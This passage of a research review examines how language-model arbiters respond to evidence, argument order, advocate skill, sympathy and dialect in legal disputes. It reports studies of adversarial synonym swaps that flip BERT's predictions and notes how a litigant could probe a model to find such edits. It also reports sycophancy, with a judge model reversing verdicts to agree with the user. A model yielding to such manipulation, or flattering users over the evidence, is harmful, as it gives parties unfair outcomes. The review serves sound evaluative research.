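The dataset has 657 Chinese civil cases. In one, a landlord claimed 142,082 yuan from a restaurant, and the two sides disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out. The restaurant filed a chat record to prove that it had closed on May 31. The judge relied on the same record to find that the restaurant had not left before July 7, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan.

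The table shows the average accuracy of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Always answering "fully supported", the most common outcome, would score about 39%.

| What the model reads | All cases | Defendant filed evidence | Defendant filed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lists | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Evidence lists and the facts it predicts from them | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
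| The court's own facts | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

Replacing the court's facts with the evidence lists lowered performance by 3.7 percentage points, and predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 of those points. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated judge's total score fell from 5.47 to 4.95 when it lost access to the court's facts, but only to 5.09 when it could no longer look up statutes.

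Models did worse in cases where the defendant offered counterevidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that counterevidence makes it harder for models to work out the facts, but their figures don't really support this, because the gap was widest (11.6 points) when the models read the court's own facts, which left no conflict to resolve. Contested cases may simply be harder to predict, perhaps because more of them end in a partial win.

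More worrying for an arbiter, both models did much worse on cases that the plaintiff lost completely if the defendant had filed no evidence. GPT-4o predicted 72% of these outcomes correctly when the defendant had filed evidence and 30% when the defendant had not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 51% and 19%. These numbers are rough because only 94 of the 657 cases ended in a complete loss, but both models seem too likely to accept unanswered claims. A plaintiff who hasn't proved their case should lose even if the defendant files nothing.

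The models also predicted too many complete wins when the plaintiff had filed many more exhibits than the defendant. This suggests that a party could gain by splitting one exhibit into several, although Liu and colleagues did not test that.

Liu and colleagues took the evidence lists from the judgments, where courts usually summarise the evidence, so even this dataset doesn't contain what the parties wrote.

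### Edits that should not matter

Another group of studies changed the text of a case in ways that should not affect the outcome. The early ones used BERT and similar models, which are far smaller than today's and which researchers train separately for each task.

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, deleted each word of a case's text in turn to see which ones the prediction depended on most, then replaced those with near-synonyms until the prediction changed. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, these replacements cut BERT's accuracy from 81% to 33%. The model only had to predict whether the state had violated any right, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

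Some of the swaps would look odd in a real filing, such as "failed to tell" becoming "faulted to tell". Training on altered texts raised the most robust model's score under attack from 39% to 69%. Augmenting the training data with whole passages translated into French and back raised it only to 46%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, got a very different result with edits that they did not tailor to the model. When they masked a single word in human-rights cases, BERT changed only 0.73% of its predictions. Legal-BERT, a version trained on legal texts, changed 0.34%. (Their text says that Legal-BERT changed at least 14.40% of its judgments, which doesn't match their own results table.)

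The difference is probably mainly because Raj and Devi searched for the words that mattered, though they could also change several words per case. A typical small edit has almost no effect, but a party that can query the model repeatedly may find one that has a large effect. Robustness to random edits is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust to edits chosen by a litigant.

Chen and colleagues also tried to train models to ignore irrelevant text. They used software to extract who did what to whom, as in "Bob robbed Alice of her car", and adjusted the model to give more weight to the links between those words than to grammar and style. The share of predictions that changed after a one-word edit fell from 0.34% to 0.25%.

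This kind of training would probably do little against a misleading account. The landlord's line that the tenant "signed for sound cupboards, and when she left one of them was ruined" is almost entirely about who did what, which is the information the method trains the model to rely on.

### Whose evidence comes last

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either. Liu and colleagues put all of the plaintiff's evidence first in one run and all of the defendant's first in another. They report that models favour the side whose evidence comes last, but the effect was large only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 18.4% of cases when the defendant's evidence came last and in 1.8% when the plaintiff's did. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.2% of cases. For GPT-4o, the two figures were 28.8% and 29.8%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

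Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, ran a more controlled experiment on newer models. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating passage, and varied which passage came last. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either only at the end or both halfway through and at the end. Each model gave 720 final ratings. The human figures used for comparison come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople.

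| Who rated | When | Exonerating passage last | Incriminating passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | At the end | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| Humans | Also halfway | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | At the end | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | Also halfway | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | At the end | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | Also halfway | 4.75 | 5.35 |

All three gave more weight to whatever came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or humans. Bessis and colleagues assigned cases at random, so small gaps in these averages may partly reflect which cases landed in which group, but the order effect remained after they adjusted for this. Lowering the models' randomness setting made almost no difference.

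The halfway rating made the order of the passages matter more for humans, and apparently for both models. It also raised GPT-4o's final ratings regardless of which passage came last. An arbitration service should therefore avoid asking a model for a provisional view before the model has read both sides.

Better instructions did not solve the problem. Bessis and colleagues told the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to reason carefully and be ready to justify the rating. Telling the models to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to also be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. Bessis and colleagues had the models answer with only a number, so they did not test written step-by-step reasoning, which might work better.

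Order effects may also depend on the material, since order had only a limited effect in the Old Bailey experiment described earlier. If an arbiter favours the side it hears last, the American Arbitration Association's procedure would tend to help claimants, because it lets them reply to the respondent's answer.

### Sympathy, victims and prestige

The best evidence that models can resist a slanted presentation comes from an experiment first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges'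 written reasons did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model, and sympathy had no effect. Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024), which compared 31 judges with 91 law students, had found the same pattern in the students.

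Prompting GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not change this. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, Posner and Saran report that the model acknowledged the sympathetic factors and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In a later lecture, covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* (2026), Posner described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none.

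Posner is sceptical about replacing judges and sees the model's formalism as a possible weakness. That formalism would help a party facing a more likeable opponent. But these experiments tested how models apply the law to undisputed facts. A model can't set aside a slanted description of the leak under the sink the way it can a defendant's character, because the leak is legally relevant and the character is not.

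Other results suggest that sympathy could still affect whom a model believes. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. Five models rated a student's character after reading either that a classmate had borrowed and returned her iPad, or that the classmate had also broken it. Her average rating on a nine-point scale was 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the iPad was broken, compared with a human benchmark of 0.5.

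These ratings measure character rather than verdicts, and each average comes from only ten runs. But character could affect a verdict when two people contradict each other about an unrecorded conversation. If the tenant stresses how long she lived with the leak, the model might also find her more believable about what the landlord said when she handed back the keys. A researcher could test this by varying how badly the landlord handled the leak and measuring whether the award for cleaning changes.

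People tend to think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented. The same study found no sign of this bias in models' ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only two models rated victims both with and without earlier consent. Both gave the maximum of 9.0 each time, so the scale may have been too short to show a difference.

Most models reacted little to an individual's prestige. Four of them sentenced an embezzler who was either a doctor or a receptionist. For three of the four models, the two sentences differed by no more than about three months, while DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale shifted the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for people.

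### Adding the defendant's own statement

Few experiments seem to rewrite one case as each party's lawyer would and then measure how the outcome changes. The closest is probably *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026), which tested whether a defendant's statement changes the verdicts of simulated jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases and statements of about 15 sentences that appealed to the jury's emotions, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then decided each case with and without the statement, playing 12 jurors with political views from conservative to liberal.

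The verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. The table shows how often it changed for some models.

| Model | Lighter verdict with the statement | Harsher verdict with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% |

For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. The average shifts were small, at most 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale. Wu's main results include no repeat runs of identical prompts, so some of the changes are noise. Noise could explain nearly all of the changes for GPT-5.5, which went in both directions about equally often. It can't easily explain the lopsided results for Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6.

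Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. Another possibility is that the statements contained admissions. In one case, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. This gives her a defence but also concedes that she stabbed him.

The statement therefore adds facts as well as emotion, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also includes no opposing statement from a victim or prosecutor, and a model playing a juror with strong political views may behave differently from one acting as a neutral arbiter. Still, the results suggest that a moving account can hurt a party's case. Wu notes that some lawyers already use simulated juries to revise what they will say to real ones.

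### One case, written by two lawyers

A better experiment would start with cases where the researcher knows all the facts, like the deposit case. One lawyer would write a plain account and a partisan account for the landlord, and another would do the same for the tenant. The arbiter would decide the case with each of the four pairs of accounts. The landlord's gain from slanting would be the difference between the award when only his account is partisan and the award when both are plain. The pair with two partisan accounts would show whether the slants cancel out.

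Both of a party's accounts would need to contain the same facts, legal arguments and amount claimed. Otherwise the experiment would also measure selective disclosure, argument quality or anchoring. To check this, annotators who don't know the purpose of the experiment could list every factual claim in each account. If a claim that could affect the award appears in only one version, the lawyer would have to rewrite that version. A model could do the first pass, as in the study by Cho and colleagues.

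The lawyers could then write a third version, free to leave out anything they like. Any further change in the award would show how much omission adds to the effect of wording and emphasis.

Human judges should decide the same cases, because a shift of 100 euros means something different if judges shift by 200. This is the expensive part. A model can read every version in a fresh prompt, but a judge who has read one version of a case can't forget it, so each version needs its own group of judges. The number of decisions needed per version is roughly:

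*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of awards between judges and *d* is the shift the researcher wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If awards vary by 250 euros and the shift is 100, *n* is 98, so the four pairs of accounts need about 400 decisions. Spamann and Klöhn had 31 judges across all four versions of their case, which was enough only because the effect of sympathy was so large. If each judge decided ten different cases, reading one version of each, about 40 judges might be enough.

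## How often the better advocate wins the same case

In a written dispute, one party may have a better writer, or a better language model to write for it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much this matters when the judge hears both sides.

The study used 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed: five from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can reach either answer, so neither side is plainly right.

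GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. Each trial drew a case at random, then one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. The judges were 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They read a summary of the facts, the legal question and the two arguments, then named a winner. Together they decided about 24,000 trials.

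### A score for persuadability

Chance decides which advocate argues which side, so each should win about half its trials if the judge ignores who is arguing. Persuadability is the distance from that half. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Suttle and Lillis pool all six pairings of the four advocates to get a judge's overall score.

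A score of 0.25 means that the average party wins 75% of the time with the better advocate and 25% of the time against that advocate. Swapping advocates would therefore change the average party's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, twice the score.

Across all pairings, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of trials, depending on the judge, although the highest score, 0.2008, corresponds to 70% rather than 71%. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials.

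The lowest averages are partly noise. Each pairing had about 100 trials, and a judge that ignored the arguments would typically split them about 54 to 46. The formula counts any departure from an even split as persuasion, so this judge would score about 0.04. But for every judge, Suttle and Lillis's significance tests rule out chance as the whole explanation.

The table shows the results for seven of the judges. The last two columns come from follow-up tests.

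| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairings | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pairing | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
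| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

### Reversing the order

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. Some models consistently favored the party in one position, as in the experiment with Polish criminal cases. Mistral Small, for example, found for the party it read first only 35% of the time.

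For some models, the evidence doesn't support Suttle and Lillis's conclusion that the order of the arguments has a significant effect on judges beyond ordinary instability. They measure instability by how often a judge gave its usual answer to a case when it read no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise would account for only about 6 percentage points of the 18% of its verdicts that changed. Rerunning the same two arguments in the same order would be a better control, since reading arguments may itself make a judge less consistent.

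At the other extreme, GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin would change 50%.

### Hearing one side and hearing both

GPT-5-nano also looks like the hardest judge in the table to persuade. The stronger advocate won only 59% of the trials it judged, about the same as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a judge with a low score may either have a firm view of the case or be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, in which case the better advocate has no advantage.

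Suttle and Lillis tested what happens when a judge hears only one side. They had each judge decide a case with no arguments, then decide it again in a fresh prompt that included an argument by GPT-5.1 for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 82%. Claude apparently had a fairly stable view of the case, while GPT-5-nano seems to have sided with whichever argument it was given, so two opposing arguments more or less cancelled out.

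A low persuadability score is therefore not enough to recommend a judge. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, make the same point about models that score research ideas. A judge that gives every idea nearly the same score will show almost no bias towards style, but it will also fail to separate sound ideas from flawed ones. So they also measured how often judges gave the higher score to the version with better content. Ordinary judges did so only 50.4% of the time. An arbitration service could similarly add cases with a clear right answer to its persuadability test.

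The one-sided test had a second version, in which the judge's first decision stayed in the conversation and the new argument came as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 11% of trials, less often than before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which may also contribute to narrators' advantage. A service that let the losing party respond to a draft award would run this risk. The American Arbitration Association's rules avoid it by never showing the parties the draft.

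People also give too little weight to the side they haven't heard. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, had students read about legal disputes and predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had found for the plaintiff. Every student read the same background facts, and the arguments added no new ones. When actors presented the arguments on video, students who heard only the plaintiff predicted 12.6 votes on average, those who heard only the defendant predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9. The students who heard one side knew the jurors had read both. They were still more confident in their predictions than the students who heard both, and generally less accurate.

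In another experiment, students showed less than half as much of this bias when they first rated how strong they expected the missing side's arguments to be. The gap between the two one-sided groups fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. A model arbiter could be asked for the same rating when a respondent files nothing, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

### What the better advocates did better

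A better advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which can improve the decision. A better advocate may also make the same points more convincingly, which can win the case without telling the judge anything new. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to find out which of these mattered more.

The advocates received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If GPT-5.1 was winning because it thought of better points, this should have helped weaker advocates catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

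They then had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, giving the lawyers' arguments to only one of the two. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates with four judges. It won an average of 61% of the time when the advocate was GPT-4o and 54% when it was GPT-5.1. The probability of getting all eight results by luck is 1 in 256, but this overstates the evidence because the judges were all choosing between arguments by the same two models.

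Content matters, but GPT-4o gained a much smaller advantage from being given the right points than GPT-5.1 had over it in most of the main trials. The rest of GPT-5.1's advantage may have come from explaining more clearly how a statute applied to the facts, which is part of good legal reasoning, not empty rhetoric.

A comparison between countries also gave weak evidence that content matters. Judges were usually more persuadable in US cases than in Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models know US law better and so can recognise a good argument about it. However, there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could easily come from the cases themselves.

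Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge, but the results were inconclusive. They agreed on 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the model judges may be responding to something that lawyers don't value.

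The advocate who made more separate arguments won 59% of the time when the judge was Qwen3 8B with reasoning, but only 43% of the time when it was Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget.

### The same information in different language

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of wording more strictly. They use *rhetorical misalignment* to mean presenting information in a way that leads the reader to a worse decision than the information supports.

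The study started with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. On average across the models, 2.81% of responses went from right to wrong. Many more went from wrong to right, and overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. This part of the study can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content, because some of the analyses were mistaken.

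In a second test, Cheng and colleagues had eight models each write an analysis from the same list of neutrally worded claims. Two simulated readers then answered the question from each analysis, one instructed to weigh evidence rationally and the other to show typical human biases. Disagreement between them might be due to the wording. They disagreed on 0.8% to 3.3% of questions for the four strongest writers, including GPT-5.1, and on up to 16% for the small models.

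The figures for the small models probably reflect lost information as well as wording. The rational reader was right 94% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro's analyses but only 75% of the time with those of one small Llama variant. If all the analyses had contained the same information, a rational reader should have done about equally well with each.

When the models could choose their own information, disagreement for the four strongest writers rose to between 10% and 12%. This suggests that a capable writer influences a reader more through the choice of facts than through phrasing. But none of these models was arguing for a side, so the small effect of wording may not hold for a partisan account.

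### No human judges to compare with

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so it is unclear whether a 60% or 70% win rate for the stronger advocate is unusual. In human courts, the choice of lawyer does affect outcomes. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder defendants in Philadelphia who could not afford a lawyer, one in five of whom were randomly assigned public defenders. Compared with appointed private lawyers, the public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19%. In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) found a smaller effect in Texas misdemeanour cases, where replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points.

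Neither figure is a benchmark for a model, because defence lawyers also investigate, negotiate with prosecutors and advise on pleas, while the advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment only wrote 300 words about a fixed set of facts. A benchmark would require an experiment, still missing, that gives experienced judges the same pairs of arguments that the models read.

### When the other side can refuse

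An aggressive style hurts a party in mediation in a way it doesn't in arbitration, because the other party can walk away. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 330 real Chinese civil disputes with a model in every role, and assigned one of five conflict styles to either one party or all parties. The table shows how often every party accepted the final proposal. The rate was 82% when no style was assigned.

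| Style | One party has it | All parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | 29% | 11% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |

Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, nearly always settled but were less satisfied than compromising or collaborating ones. A mediator that counts only settlements could therefore miss that one side is giving in.

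The study doesn't report whether competing parties got better terms when they settled, which a party choosing a style would want to know. If the landlord in the deposit case faces the same odds, competing cuts his chance of a settlement from 82% to 29%. To come out ahead, his settlements must be worth more than about 2.8 times as much to him as those he would reach without competing, measured against no deal. The real penalty may be smaller, because some mediations probably failed when the competing party refused a reasonable proposal. The mediator also received the facts of each dispute, so the simulation, which shows how a combative party fares, provides little evidence about a dishonest one.

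### From agreed facts to disputed ones

Suttle and Lillis's judges also received an agreed statement of the facts, so an advocate who misdescribed an event would have contradicted a document the judge had. In the deposit case, the arbiter has to work out the facts from two accounts that are each written to slant them. A skilful writer could well have more influence there than in these trials, though this is an inference. In some disputes, a skilful writer may have less influence, because the 15 appeals were chosen for being close, whereas a dated photograph or a signed report can settle a factual question however well the other side writes.

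The advocates also never saw each other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls a similar arrangement *double consultancy* and compares it with debate to measure how much rebuttal contributes. Rebuttal should help against a misleading account only when the other side knows the missing fact. The tenant, for example, knows about the leak and could raise it, but doesn't know about the varnishing invoice.

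A researcher could test this directly with Suttle and Lillis's design by giving each advocate a private file of facts and giving the judge no agreed statement. Each advocate would have to be candid in half the trials and could mislead without lying in the other half. If a party did better when only its advocate could mislead, the difference would measure how much skilful misrepresentation helps.

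### Should the better argument win?

One objection is that a judge is supposed to respond to good arguments. In The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*, Suttle agrees that there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue, but says a judge shouldn't be swayed by an especially skilled advocate.

The best evidence for the reply comes from an older experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which models argued about questions on a short story that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate between two models and 54% after hearing from a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because skill helped the side with the right answer more, while more persuasive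 single advisers made them less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found something similar for claims about Covid and climate. Confident but wrong single advisers sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy. Debate was more robust, though its results still depended on speaking order and the strength of the models.

Khan and colleagues' results are compatible with Suttle and Lillis's. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so greater skill was available to both sides. Suttle and Lillis deliberately made the advocates unequal and assigned them at random, so the stronger one was equally likely to represent the party with the better or the worse case. A service could reduce this imbalance by offering both parties the same drafting model, but that wouldn't equalise what the parties know or how well they can explain it to the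 model.

Khan and colleagues' debaters could also quote the story. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only marked quotations. These quotations are a form of hard evidence, which doesn't exist for what the landlord said when he took back the keys.

Arguing for the truth may give an advocate little advantage when the judge gets no feedback on its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When nobody told them whether their final answers were right, a model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already confident in their own answer. These people had a single adviser, so the result may not carry over to a model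 that hears two sides, although such an arbiter also rarely learns whether its decisions were right.

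## Dialect, language proficiency and literacy

An honest party can lose credibility because of how it writes. Suppose two tenants have the same scratched floor, leak and landlord, but one writes fluent standard English and the other writes in a dialect, in a second language, or with difficulty. If the first tenant gets more of her deposit back, she has gained money from her writing, and anyone who can pay a lawyer or an editor can get the same advantage.

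The second tenant could lose out in at least four ways:

- *Misunderstanding.* In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), "the sink be leaking" means that it leaks regularly. An arbiter that reads this as "the sink is leaking" misses the fact that the problem kept coming back.
- *Stereotype.* The arbiter understands every word but associates that way of writing with carelessness or dishonesty.
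- *Missing detail.* A tenant who finds writing hard may send three lines and not attach the messages about the leak.
- *Hedging and politeness.* A tenant who writes "sorry, maybe I am wrong, but I think I told you about the sink" may only be polite. Models tend to mark down hedged statements, so she could lose credit for a fact she remembers well.

Very few experiments measure whether a model believes an account. Experiments on dialect mostly measure which traits a model attributes to a writer, and experiments on second-language writers and schooling measure how well a model answers the writer. An experiment on consumer complaints comes closest to measuring belief, because its models decided what the writer should get.

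### The same content in two dialects

Sociolinguists use *matched-guise* tests to separate what people say from how they say it. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker, so any difference in their ratings should come from the language.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Without mentioning race, they put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to various adjectives when the tweet was in AAVE and when it was in Standard American English.

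The models associated AAVE with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "suspicious". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded in people, going back to 1933. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were all positive.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran mock trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. When the crime was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in AAVE and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for AAVE texts and 22.8% for Standard American English texts.

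These texts were ordinary tweets with no bearing on guilt, so the trials show that dialect can change a verdict when the model has nothing else to base it on, but not how much dialect matters in a case with evidence such as invoices and photographs. The figures combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets, so part of the gap may come from differences in topic, although Hofmann and colleagues report that both kinds of test gave similar results.

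In a human experiment they cite, which is more like a dispute, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi and found him less trustworthy when he gave it in AAVE. Repeating this with a model would directly measure belief in an account, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Larger models processed AAVE better but showed more prejudice against it. Training on human feedback improved models' statements about African Americans but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

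### What later models show

Researchers have since found similar biases in newer models, though some of the effects are small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. When the prompt was about screening tenants, the models were about 3% more likely to attach a negative adjective to a speaker of AAVE than to someone saying the same thing in Standard American English, and about 20% less likely to attach a positive one. But changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person liked red or blue, moved the scores only modestly less than changing the dialect did.

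Prestige seems to matter as well as race. In the same tenant test, the models favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard, but were about 20% more likely to attach negative adjectives to Nigerian Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how difficult a variety was for the models to process and how negatively they judged its speakers. This is weak evidence that misunderstanding contributes to stereotyping, because the correlation is based on only four data points, one for each variety.

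*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides older, more direct evidence of misunderstanding. Native speakers of ten varieties of English rated ChatGPT's replies to letters and messages in their own variety. They rated its comprehension 9% worse for the eight less prestigious varieties, which included Indian, Scottish and Jamaican English, than for standard American and British English. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but more stereotyping.

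The problem also occurs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found bias, usually moderate to large, in nearly every combination of model and trait they tested. Friendliness was one exception to the negative pattern, and people also rate dialect speakers well on that trait.

### Two texts side by side

An arbiter usually reads two accounts together, while most dialect experiments show the model one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements on 2,019 pairs of tweets, each an AAVE original and its Standard American English translation. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits: intelligence, calmness, sophistication, politeness, articulation, determination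 and their opposites.

They measured the gap for each trait with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of the standard tweet's score minus the AAVE tweet's score) / (standard deviation of those differences)

When the models rated tweets one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The gaps were often small to moderate, with *d* between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions in one prompt, most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's average *d* rose by 52%, and its gap became large for every trait except determination. Other versions of Llama were biased in the same direction, but rating both versions together did not consistently increase their bias.

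A modest difference in scores can produce a large *d*, because *d* also depends on how consistent the difference is. If a model scored the AAVE tweet one point lower in half the pairs and the same in the other half, *d* would be 1, which counts as large.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying this result to disputes. Honesty was not one of the 12 traits, and someone can seem inarticulate and still be believed. The paired tweets had the same meaning, so the model could respond only to the difference in language, whereas a landlord's and a tenant's accounts also differ in content. Still, the experiment suggests that putting both accounts in one prompt, which helps counter the narrator's advantage, could make dialect matter more.

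Telling the model about the dialect doesn't seem to help. In side-by-side ratings, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini showed larger gaps when the prompt said which tweet was in AAVE. Bui and colleagues likewise found that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than writing in it. An instruction to make allowances for a party's dialect could therefore increase the bias. Asking for fair ratings reduced the gaps in many cases, but Kondapally and colleagues found that the effect depended on the prompt's wording and varied between runs.

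They also tried to shrink the gaps in Llama 3.1 8B's ratings by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples, to give each AAVE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets alone, the gaps shrank for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, but grew for several other traits, including intelligence and articulation. When it rated them side by side, the gaps shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression, but grew for the other eight traits. The training scores came from tweets rated alone, which may be why the fine-tuning carried over so badly to side-by-side ratings.

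### Writing in a second language

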